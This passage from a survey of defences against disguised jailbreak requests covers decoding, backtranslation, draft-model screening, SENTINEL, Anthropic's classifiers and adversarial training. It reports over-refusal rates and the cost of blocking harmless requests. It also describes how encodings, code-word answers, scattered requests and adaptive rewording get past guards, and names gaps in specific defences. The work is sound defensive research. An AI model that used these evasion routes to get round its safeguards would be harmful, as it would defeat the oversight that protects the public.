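When a defender knows which encodings to expect, ordinary software can reverse many of them. DecipherGuard checks for Base64, Caesar ciphers and Zulu before Llama Guard 3 classifies the request. It decodes Base64 with a standard program, translates Zulu, and tries every shift of a Caesar cipher until a language detector detects English. With this step and some extra training of the guard, the blocking rate rose from 2.6% to 98.7% for Base64, from 4.8% to 84.9% for Caesar ciphers and from 32.7% to 76.3% for Zulu.

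Decoding accounts for only part of the improvement. Yang and colleagues also tested each of the two changes separately on ten kinds of attack, including the three encodings. Decoding alone raised the share of attacks blocked from 57.7% to 76.2%. If decoding affected only the encoded requests, the share of those blocked rose from an average of 13% to about 75%.

Training alone raised the overall figure to 92.3%. To reach that figure, the trained guard must have blocked at least 74% of the encoded requests without decoding them, even if it stopped every attack of the other seven kinds. It may have learned to treat encoded text itself as a sign of danger, since every encoded example in its training was harmful.

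This could be a problem for ordinary users, because many people write Arabic in Latin letters or send messages in Zulu without trying to hide anything. The complete system wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless prompts it was tested on, all of which were in plain English. Yang and colleagues left harmless encoded text, unfamiliar encodings and attackers who adapt to the system for later work.

### Recovering, decoding and screening again

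The system in *Blind, Not Weak* doesn't need a separate program for each encoding. It uses the target model to produce plainer views of the request, in three steps:

1. If the message includes an image, the target model transcribes all the text in it. The system adds this to any text in the message.
2. The target model restates the combined text as a direct request in one or two sentences, without answering it. The guard judges this restatement.
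3. In the strictest version, the guard also judges the combined text from before the restatement. The system blocks the request if the guard flags either view.

If the guard flags nothing, the target model answers the original message. The system needs no extra training and works with any guard that accepts text, but it roughly doubles both the calls to the target model and the waiting time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with five guards and two small target models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They encoded 100 harmful goals in 11 ways. Five of these change the text, using set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 or computer code. The other six put the request in an image, for example as a flowchart, in faint letters or scattered across a grid. To measure over-refusal, they used 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous, each sent once as text and once as an image.

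### Showing the guard new text

Transcribing an image gives the guard text it did not have before, and restating the transcription rewords that text. Zhang and colleagues measured the two effects separately by changing only the guard's input. The table shows WildGuard's block rates, in per cent, on the six image encodings. Qwen2.5-VL did the transcribing and restating.

| What WildGuard received | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
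|---|---|---|
| The message without its image | 9 | 0 |
| An exact transcription | 92 | 69 |
| The transcription reworded but not decoded | 42 | 46 |
| The decoded request | 69 | 48 |

The exact transcription caught the most attacks. Rewording it without decoding lost much of the gain, probably because the wording became vaguer. The transcription kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, compared with 40% for the decoded version and 25% for the reworded version. The decoded version caught fewer attacks than the transcription but also caused fewer false alarms.

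Before transcription, WildGuard blocked none of the harmful requests in five of the six image encodings. The sixth left part of the request in the message's text. After transcription and decoding, WildGuard blocked 67% to 90% of the requests, except in the grid encoding, where it blocked 29%. A short restatement often left out pieces of the request scattered across the grid. When WildGuard also judged the full transcription, it blocked 84% of the grid requests.

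The increase in blocked harmless requests depended heavily on the guard. The next table shows how many percentage points an exact transcription added to each guard's block rates on images.

| Guard | Added blocking of harmful requests | Added blocking of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 9 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 17 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 |

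GuardReasoner-VL gained the least from transcription because it can already read images. The other four guards can't, so they also let through harmless requests that they would have wrongly blocked as text. Transcription brings those mistakes back, but Llama Guard 3 made far fewer of them than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, so transcription has a much smaller downside with that guard.

Rewording the instruction for the decoding step didn't give a similar gain. Zhang and colleagues tested three equivalent wordings with WildGuard. Compared with the original, one alternative blocked 13 percentage points more attacks but also 23 points more harmless requests. The other blocked slightly fewer attacks and 13 points more harmless requests. These changes mostly made the system stricter without improving its ability to tell attacks from harmless requests.

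### Counting the best encoding for each goal

An attacker can choose a different encoding for each harmful goal, so the average success rate of the encodings is a poor measure of the risk. Zhang and colleagues instead count a goal as achieved if any encoding in the set obtains a harmful answer. The result is the best-of-suite attack success rate. Let $w_e(g) = 1$ if encoding $e$ succeeds on goal $g$ and 0 if it fails. For a set of goals $G$ and a set of encodings $E$, the rate is

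$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{e\in E} w_e(g).$$

Suppose that the library's chatbot protects the endings of ten detective novels, and a visitor tries five encodings on each.

| Encoding | Novels whose endings it reveals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 20% |
| B | 3 | 10% |
| C | 4 and 5 | 20% |
| D | 2 and 6 | 20% |
| E | 7 | 10% |

The average success rate is 16%, but the visitor learns the endings of seven of the ten novels, so the best-of-suite rate is 70%. In general, this rate is at least as high as the best single encoding's rate and no higher than the sum of the rates for all the encodings. Where it falls between those limits depends on how much the successes overlap. Here only novel 2 appears twice, so the rate is close to the upper limit of 80%.

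The difference mattered just as much in the real tests. With WildGuard, transcription and decoding, nine of the 11 encodings each succeeded on less than 10% of goals against Qwen2.5-VL. The average across encodings was 10.8%, but for 68% of the goals, at least one encoding succeeded.

The measure has a weakness, since an error by the judge on any of the 11 answers can count as a success. Compared with human labels, the judge model wrongly called 5% of safe answers harmful and missed 23% of harmful ones. Comparisons between defences scored by the same judge are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

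### What the extra protection costs

The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's best-of-suite attack success rate and over-refusal rate as percentages. "Decoding" includes transcription, and "re-screening" adds the guard's check of the text before decoding.

| Guard | Attack success, guard alone | With decoding | With re-screening | Over-refusal, guard alone | With decoding | With re-screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
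| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 61.8 |

Without a guard, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded for 89% of goals, and the model refused 25.8% of harmless requests. For InternVL3, the same rates were 94% and 59.8%. The complete system with re-screening lowered attack success on InternVL3 to between 49% and 69%, but raised refusals of harmless requests to between 64% and 91%.

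None of the 30 combinations of guard, target model and defence brought attack success down to 40%, whatever their level of over-refusal. The lowest attack success rate was 43%, for WildGuard with re-screening, which refused 83.3% of the harmless requests.

Llama Guard 3 offers a much better compromise, though its protection is still weak. With re-screening, it refused only 35.5% of the harmless requests, but attacks succeeded on 49% of goals. Repeated runs of the same configuration differed by up to ten points in attack success, so the six-point difference from WildGuard may be due to chance. The difference of nearly 48 points in over-refusal is far too large to explain this way.

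Re-screening lowered attack success in all ten pairs of guard and target, and eight of the reductions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the changes from decoding alone remained significant. Decoding often blocked one type of encoding, but the attacker then succeeded with another. With WildGuard, decoding cut the success rate from 12% to 1% for requests written in set theory and from 14% to 4% for those in formal logic, but requests hidden in programming tasks still succeeded 46% of the time.

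Requests hidden in programming tasks are difficult to recover because the restatement tends to describe the task and omit the request in its data. The target model can still assemble that request while completing the program. On Qwen2.5-VL, only 4% of the restatements for this encoding preserved the original request. None did for Base64, but the target also couldn't understand those requests well enough to answer them.

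Decoding made Llama Guard 3 worse for the same reason. It blocked 94% of harmful requests in their original code but only 21% after decoding. It also blocked 61% of harmless requests in the same kind of code, compared with 10% in plain text. Re-screening returned requests to the guard in their original code, which helps explain why attack success fell from 78% to 49%.

### Limits of the result

Much of the statistical case for re-screening depends on this one encoding. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, decoding significantly improved protection in nine of the ten pairs, but re-screening added a significant benefit in only two. The best-of-suite rate is useful for assessing protection against an attacker who uses a known set of encodings, but the comparison between defences can change if that set changes.

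Zhang and colleagues found no system that combined low attack success with moderate over-refusal, though they present this as a property of the systems they tested, not a proven limit. Using WildGuard with re-screening together with semantic smoothing, which votes over summaries, lowered attack success on Qwen2.5-VL to 30%, but over-refusal stayed at 84%.

With Qwen2.5-VL and no transcription or decoding, no guard could bring attack success below 56% at any threshold that kept over-refusal at or below 60%. A decoder with about ten times as many parameters helped with the grid but did worse on some text encodings. That comparison left out the programming tasks, so it doesn't show whether a stronger decoder would close the largest remaining gap.

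The over-refusal rates are not reliable forecasts for a public chatbot. The harmless requests were chosen because they sound dangerous, and InternVL3 already refused most of them without a guard. The tests also covered only small open models and no commercial system.

The researchers tried attacks aimed at the defence. Splitting a request between the message and its image worked poorly, because the system combines the two before the guard checks them. One such split succeeded on 28% of goals against WildGuard alone and on 5% after the researchers added transcription and decoding.

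An attacker that could revise each request using the system's replies succeeded on 38% of goals against WildGuard with decoding, using up to eight revisions. A similar attack without feedback succeeded on 7%. When the system also used re-screening, the revising attacker's success rate was 25%. Against decoding alone, this attacker got some answer for 94% of goals, but most of these answers were harmless because it had often removed the details that would have made a full answer dangerous, so that the short restatement would look innocent.

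## Judging the answer together with the request

A chatbot's answer often shows what an attacker wants more clearly than his request does, because the answer helps him only if it contains what he wanted. If a visitor spells his question backwards, the library's guard may pass it as nonsense. But if the chatbot replies in plain English that the gardener stole the necklace, a guard that reads the reply doesn't have to decode anything. The same is true when the question is hidden in a story.

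### Guessing the request from the answer

An early method of this kind came from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. It has three steps:

1. The target model writes a draft answer. If the draft is a refusal, the system refuses.
2. A second language model reads only the draft and guesses what request produced it. If several requests would fit, it must give the most harmful one.
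3. The target model receives the guess as a new request. If it refuses the guess, the system refuses the original request too. Otherwise, the user gets the draft.

Suppose the visitor asks for a letter from the detective to an old friend, and the chatbot drafts one explaining how the gardener took the necklace. The second model receives only the letter and infers that the request was "Explain who stole the necklace". The chatbot refuses that inferred request, so the visitor never receives the letter. Rewording the original request can change the inferred one only by changing what the chatbot writes.

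The table gives defence success rates in per cent on 50 harmful requests disguised by PAIR. "Rating the answer" means asking the target model how harmful its own draft is.

| Target model | How PAIR ran | No defence | Rating the answer | Paraphrasing the request | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Against the bare model | 36 | 66 | 78 | 88 |
| | Against the defended model | 36 | 46 | 64 | 76 |
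| Llama 2 13B | Against the bare model | 64 | 82 | 90 | 98 |
| | Against the defended model | 64 | 68 | 54 | 94 |
| Vicuna 13B | Against the bare model | 8 | 32 | 80 | 94 |
| | Against the defended model | 8 | 6 | 4 | 56 |

Backtranslation beat the self-rating in every row. A model trained to refuse plain harmful requests may still be bad at grading text, but backtranslation only requires it to refuse. Backtranslation's lead over paraphrasing grew for all three models when PAIR could adapt to the defence, though PAIR still succeeded on 44% of requests with Vicuna. These rates make every defence look more effective than it is, because an attack counted as successful only if a judge rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

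On ordinary requests, backtranslation roughly doubled Vicuna's average response time, from 42 to 87 seconds. Most of the extra time was spent answering the guessed request, and the user never sees that answer. Stopping it after 20 tokens, enough to recognise a refusal, cut the average to 50 seconds.

Choosing the most harmful guess causes false alarms because many requests can lead to the same answer. For example, a visitor might ask for a summary of chapter nine, in which the detective finds an empty jewel case in the gardener's shed. Almost everyone who receives the summary will have asked about the chapter, but the most harmful request that fits it is "What evidence shows who stole the necklace?" The chatbot refuses that question, so it withholds the harmless summary too.

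Yihan Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by checking each guess against the draft. Write $x'$ for the guess and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the first $N$ tokens of the draft. The target model $T$ gives the average log-likelihood

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P_T(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

If $\ell$ is $-2$ or lower, meaning a typical token probability of about 14% or less, the system ignores the guess and returns the draft. This removes guesses that don't fit the answer, such as a question about the thief when the draft gives the library's opening hours. It can't remove the guess about chapter nine, which fits the answer well but isn't what the visitor asked.

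The backtranslation paper doesn't report an over-refusal rate, but its quality scores allow a rough estimate. Vicuna's answers to 80 harmless prompts averaged 6.80 out of 10 without a defence, 6.34 with backtranslation and 6.11 with backtranslation but no filter. The system returns the original draft unless it refuses, so wrong refusals should account for most of the drop. If each wrong refusal scored the minimum of 1, the system refused about 8% of the prompts with the filter and 12% without it. GPT-3.5's score dropped much less, from 8.71 to 8.60.

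### Trial answers from small models

Backtranslation can't begin until the target model has written a draft. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) instead get trial answers from a model more than 500 times smaller than their largest targets. They can do this because a jailbreak written for one model often works on others, including much smaller ones.

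A small draft model, either OPT-125M or SmolLM-135M, writes 20 answers to the request. An ordinary guard, Llama Guard 2, reads the request with each draft and labels the draft safe or unsafe. The system also treats refusals by the draft model as signs of harm. If more than 15% of the drafts (at least four of the 20) count as unsafe, the system blocks the request. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and no guard checks that answer.

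The drafts can be poorly written, because no user reads them. A tiny model asked for the detective's letter might produce only a clumsy paragraph about a gardener and a necklace, but a guard given the library's rule could still use it to judge the request. Almost none of the drafts for ordinary instructions were unsafe, while many disguised harmful requests produced at least a few unsafe drafts.

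With OPT-125M, the system reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 given only the request. Most of this came from GCG's gibberish strings, where the reduction was 57%, compared with 7.7% for AutoDAN's readable prompts. Compared with Llama Guard 2 given the target model's full answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7%, so the benefit varied greatly between attacks and target models.

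The system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack. The guard that read only requests took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, while the guard that waited for a full answer took more than 334 seconds in the slowest case. A guard that reads the answer as the target model writes it would also avoid most of that wait. For harmless requests, the drafts added 0.59% to the total time, and the system let 98% of them through, the same share as Llama Guard 2 alone. Those requests were everyday writing and reasoning tasks, not borderline ones.

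Cai and colleagues suggest that even one unsafe draft in 20 is a warning sign, but their main tests required four, so a disguised request that produces two would pass. They argue that differences in vocabulary between the draft and target models make it hard to fool both. However, an attacker may not need to fool the draft model, because the decode gap applies here too and the draft model is much weaker at decoding. If he uses an encoding that only the target model can decode, the draft model will probably write 20 harmless pieces of nonsense.

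### Matching the answer to the request

SENTINEL, the defence that Luoyu Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, compares the original request with the target model's answer, without asking a model to describe the user's intent. It looks for parts of the two that have similar meanings, on the assumption that the wording that disguises the request will have no counterpart in the answer.

The system runs after every ten tokens of the answer, up to ten times. At each check, it goes through these steps:

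1. It cuts the request and the answer so far into overlapping stretches of 5, 10 and 15 tokens and describes each stretch by the target model's internal activity.
2. It gives every stretch a weight, with the highest weights going to stretches of the request and the answer that match.
3. It deletes the tokens with low weights. Using five different cut-offs gives up to five shortened texts, and the system keeps the two that are least alike.
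4. It measures how far the model's activity on these two texts points in a direction associated with refusal. If the average is too high, it stops the answer and adds a refusal.

For the second step, write $p$ and $q$ for the weights on stretches of the request and the answer, with each set adding up to 1. Let $D_{xy}$ hold the distances in meaning between the two texts, and $D_{xx}$ and $D_{yy}$ the distances within each. The system looks for the weights that minimise

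$$p^{\top}D_{xy}\,q - \alpha\left(p^{\top}D_{xx}\,p + q^{\top}D_{yy}\,q\right).$$

The first term is small when the heavily weighted parts of the request resemble those of the answer. On its own, it could put all the weight on the closest pair, so the second term rewards spreading the weights over stretches of text with different meanings. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.25. In the detective's letter, "how the necklace case ended" would match "it was the gardener who took the necklace", while an instruction to use an affectionate tone would match very little.

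The table gives results in per cent. The borderline questions are harmless but alarming ones from OR-Bench.

| Target model | PAIR success, undefended | PAIR success, SENTINEL | AutoDAN success, undefended | AutoDAN success, SENTINEL | Borderline questions refused, undefended | Borderline questions refused, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
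| Llama 3 8B | 18.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 29.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.0 | 2.0 | 90.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67.3 | 7.3 | 84.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 20.8 |

SENTINEL also did much better than Intention Analysis against readable disguises. On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN succeeded 0.3% of the time with SENTINEL and 9.3% with the two-turn version of Intention Analysis. Another attack scatters the harmful request through a puzzle. The models often failed to solve the puzzle, but when they solved it, their answers contained the hidden content in fluent text. With SENTINEL, this attack succeeded between 2.0% and 5.0% of the time.

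SENTINEL's over-refusal, which the researchers describe as low, is low mainly in comparison with its rivals. The defence Circuit Breaker, which retrains the model to disrupt harmful answers from within, refused 67.9% of the borderline questions on Mistral. SENTINEL refused between a fifth and a third of them. On everyday requests it refused 1.6% to 3.1%, compared with 0.5% to 0.9% for the undefended models.

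The threshold was expected to affect about 2.5% of harmless prompts. Ten independent checks at that rate would wrongly stop about 22% of answers, but SENTINEL added only one to two percentage points, probably because successive checks read almost the same text.

The researchers estimate that SENTINEL adds less than 10% to the time needed for an answer. Each check took about 0.17 seconds on short prompts and 0.43 seconds on the longest. An attack usually ends after a few checks, but a harmless answer goes through all ten. On the longest prompts, ten checks would take about 4.3 seconds, which is under 10% only if the answer takes more than 43 seconds to write.

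Ten checks spaced ten tokens apart also cover only the first 100 tokens of the answer. An attacker could ask for a long, innocent introduction before the part he wants. The adaptive attacks in the study tried to cause errors in the matching step and didn't exploit this gap. An operator could close it by checking the whole answer, but this would take more computation.

### Why Anthropic's guard reads both texts

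Anthropic calls its guards Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules, or constitution, that it uses to generate their training data. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that could get past both of the separate guards in the January 2025 version.

In one attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through a harmless text, such as a computer program, and has the model put them together. The guard that checks requests receives only the pieces. In another, the user has the model answer in agreed code words, such as a vegetable for each character's name, so the guard that checks answers receives only "the leek took it". Backtranslation would have the same problem with coded answers, since its second model receives only the answer.

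The exchange classifier that replaced them checks the answer in small batches, together with the request. If the model reassembles a scattered question in its answer, the result often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. The list of vegetables lets the classifier decode the answer. No special training was necessary, because the classifier that Anthropic had trained on requests also worked well on whole exchanges.

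Such disguises also make the answers worse. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack of this kind and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Reading every exchange with a capable classifier is expensive. Suppose that a cheap first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange and sends a share $r$ of exchanges to a second stage costing $c_2$. The average cost is

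$$c_1 + r\,c_2.$$

In Anthropic's first staged system, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage uses 77% of it. Making the second stage more efficient would save little, so the researchers looked for a first stage that needed less compute.

They replaced it with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the target model's internal activity at each token and turns it into a harm score. The probe needs little extra compute because it reuses what the target model has already calculated. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, the average compute falls to about 0.055,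 roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't flag an answer. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, even though a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. An ordinary training method would lead the probe to flag these harmless openings, so the researchers gave the most weight to the tokens it scored as most likely to be harmful.

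For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores overlapped less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a disadvantage for a guard against biological and chemical weapons.

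### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid people to attack each system and try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute relative to the older system | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production requests refused |
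|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate guards | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) estimated the cost of guards from Anthropic's prices and the number of tokens each guard read and wrote. By this estimate, the first system added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the older system in the table added as much, the final one would add less than 1%.

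Refusals fell by less than the often-quoted drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper, but the version of the older system in this comparison refused only 0.073% of requests. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the older system's rate, the final system would be expected to have about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and it would have one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This combined result is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps, although the target models and some of the questions changed between tests.

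In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found one method that got it to answer all eight questions at half the normal detail. The paid testers had found no such method for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This result for the final system may therefore depend partly on who attacked it.

### The guards in use in late 2026

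The published refusal rate of 0.05% applies to one set of weapons topics on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's newer models are more capable, and their safeguards affect more users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions were flagged at the model's launch in June. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and a flag on Fable 5 usually leads to an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal.

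Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the classifiers look both for requests to do restricted biology tasks and for harmful output. The company accepted many false positives at launch because it considered the possible harm catastrophic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. It still blocked work such as virology and toxicology.

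New classifiers can also target specific attacks. Anthropic introduced one in July that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure is for a known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so comparing them helps show how much the safeguards disrupt ordinary work. As paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack got its harmful answer from the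 fallback model, after the classifiers had kept the attacker away from the stronger one. The current version, released in November, keeps the division between a guarded Fable and a less restricted Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI has also used a two-stage system, which it described in 2025. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the texts that are. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for attempts to obtain harmful help, so it doesn't have to flag most ordinary questions about biology.

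SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) suggests why a separate guard is useful even when the target model has safety training. With its biology classifiers switched off, an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

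### Answers that reveal nothing

Suppose a visitor trying to find out who stole the necklace has ruled out everyone except the cook and the gardener. He asks the library's chatbot whether the cook was away on the night of the theft, and the chatbot says yes, so he now knows that the gardener stole it. Yet backtranslation might produce "Where was the cook that night?", a draft model would write something equally harmless, and an exchange classifier would receive an innocent question followed by an innocent answer.

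An exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, can catch a harmful question whose pieces are scattered across the request if the target model puts them together in its answer. If the user instead combines several harmless answers in his own notebook, the result never appears in a request or an answer, so a guard that reads only the latest exchange has no harmful text to find.

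## Training classifiers on rewordings found by automated search

SRD-GUARD searches for a revealing rewording each time a request arrives. A defender can also search before deployment for disguises that get past the guard, then train the guard on them, a method called adversarial training. This doesn't slow down ordinary requests, because the search is already finished. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on text generated from written rules, whereas adversarial training mainly uses examples the guard got wrong.

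### The loop and its labels

The loop has five steps:

1. Take a request with a known label and generate a rewording of it.
2. Check that the rewording still asks for the same thing, and discard it if it doesn't.
3. Show the rewording to the guard.
4. If the guard gives the wrong label, add the rewording to the training data with the original request's label.
5. Retrain the guard, then search for rewordings that get past the new version.

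Each rewording inherits the label of the original request, so nobody has to label it by hand. The label is reliable only if the rewording keeps the original aim. Suppose the search starts from "Who stole the necklace?", which the library's guard should block. A request for a letter in which the detective explains how the case ended has the same aim, because the letter would name the thief. If the search instead produces a request for a letter about the detective's retirement, that aim is gone and the guard should pass it. Without step 2, the loop would record this as a miss and train the guard to block harmless letters.

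*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that an attacking model softens its goal unless its instructions forbid this. For example, the attacking model might turn a request to argue for a position into a request to argue against it, so that the target model answers a harmless question.

Collecting only the guard's misses makes the labelling problem worse, because a good guard will disagree with a wrong label. Suppose that a share $d$ of the rewordings of harmful requests have become harmless, and the guard correctly passes a share $s$ of those. It also misses a share $m$ of the rewordings that are still harmful. The share of recorded misses with a wrong label is then

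$$\frac{ds}{ds+(1-d)m}.$$

With 1,000 rewordings, $d = 10\%$, $s = 95\%$ and $m = 10\%$, the guard passes 95 harmless rewordings and 90 harmful ones, so just over half of the recorded misses have the wrong label. If the guard improves and $m$ falls to 2%, that share rises to 84%. A check that removed nine in ten of the changed rewordings would cut these shares to about 10% and 35%, so the check matters more as the guard improves.

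### Searching against the current guard

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard against an attacker that improves at the same time. The attacker's collection of disguise strategies grows from 50 to 200 during training. The guard starts as Qwen3Guard, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and goes through 20 rounds.

In each round, the attacker tries up to 20 times to get the guard to mislabel each request. It stops at the first success, and if every attempt fails, the last attempt becomes the training example. The attacker also disguises harmless requests to try to make the guard flag them. A separate model, Gemma 4, removes rewordings that change the task or the correct label.

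Each round uses only 500 examples, half disguised and half in their original wording, and 90% of them are harmless. Write $x$ for an original request, $\tilde{x}$ for its rewording, $y$ for their shared label and $G$ for the guard. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(G(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(G(x), y\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second term keeps the guard accurate on plain requests while it learns to recognise disguised ones.

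On nine collections of harmful requests, the trained guard blocked 95.0% on average, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. Qi and colleagues also trained other versions to see where the improvement came from. A version trained on a fixed set of disguises, which the final attacker wrote in advance, blocked 89.6%. A version trained against an attacker that had the same 200 strategies, but could search against the guard as it changed, blocked 92.5%. Letting the attacker develop new strategies during training added the remaining 2.5 points.

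Qi and colleagues tested the guard on unfamiliar disguises by applying 30 strategies to 100 harmful requests. The strategies came from families that neither the attacker nor the guard had used in training. An early version of the guard let through 54% of the resulting prompts, and a guard trained against a fixed collection of 50 strategies let through 49%. The final version let through 26%, so variety in training clearly helped against new disguises, but nobody had adapted these prompts to the guard.

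The final guard passed nearly all the harmless questions in six standard test sets, which cover material such as science exams and school mathematics. It did less well on harmless questions that are easier to mistake for harmful ones, passing 97.6% of those in XSTest, which are worded alarmingly, but only 80.0% of those in JBB-Behaviors, which resemble harmful requests. YuFeng-XGuard, the next-best guard at catching harmful requests, passed 94.0% and 59.0% on the same two sets.

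These pass rates depended on the harmless training examples, as the table shows. The figures are the percentages that the guard passed. PIQA is a set of everyday practical questions.

| Training data | PIQA | Harmless JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8 | 80.0 |
| Harmless requests only in their original wording | 81.5 | 59.0 |
| No harmless requests | 58.2 | 25.0 |

The two reduced versions caught more harmful requests than the full method, so a test of catch rates alone would have ranked them higher. But they seem to have become more likely to flag any request, harmful or not. If every elaborate letter in the training data hides a harmful request, the guard can fit the data by learning only to block elaborate letters.

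### Training the model that answers

OpenAI has used the same kind of loop on a much larger scale, but to train the target model itself. The attacker, GPT-Red, mainly writes prompt injections, texts meant to make a model break instructions it should obey. Direct injections appear in the conversation itself, while indirect ones are placed in something an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

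*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-play in which an attacker and several defending models learn together. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds. A defender earns one only if it both resists the attack and completes the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

Programs and language models check each attack, and an invalid one earns no reward. In training on harmful user requests, the system rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing materially new. A valid attack must therefore still request a harmful capability, not just mention the same topic.

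In early runs with a single defender, the attacker tended to converge on one narrow style of attack. Wallace and colleagues found that using more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, led the attacker to search for each model's weaknesses. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out whole datasets and the entire area of agents that write software. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

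OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a much smaller figure: GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure also measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data, so a different attacker might do better.

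OpenAI reports that the training left normal capabilities unaffected in tests that included over-refusal, but it published no figures. GPT-Red has had less training on disguised harmful requests than on prompt injection, so its results are only indirect evidence about the disguises a guard has to recognise. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single Nvidia A100 chip to find universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue automated testing after release.

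### Starting from failures in live traffic

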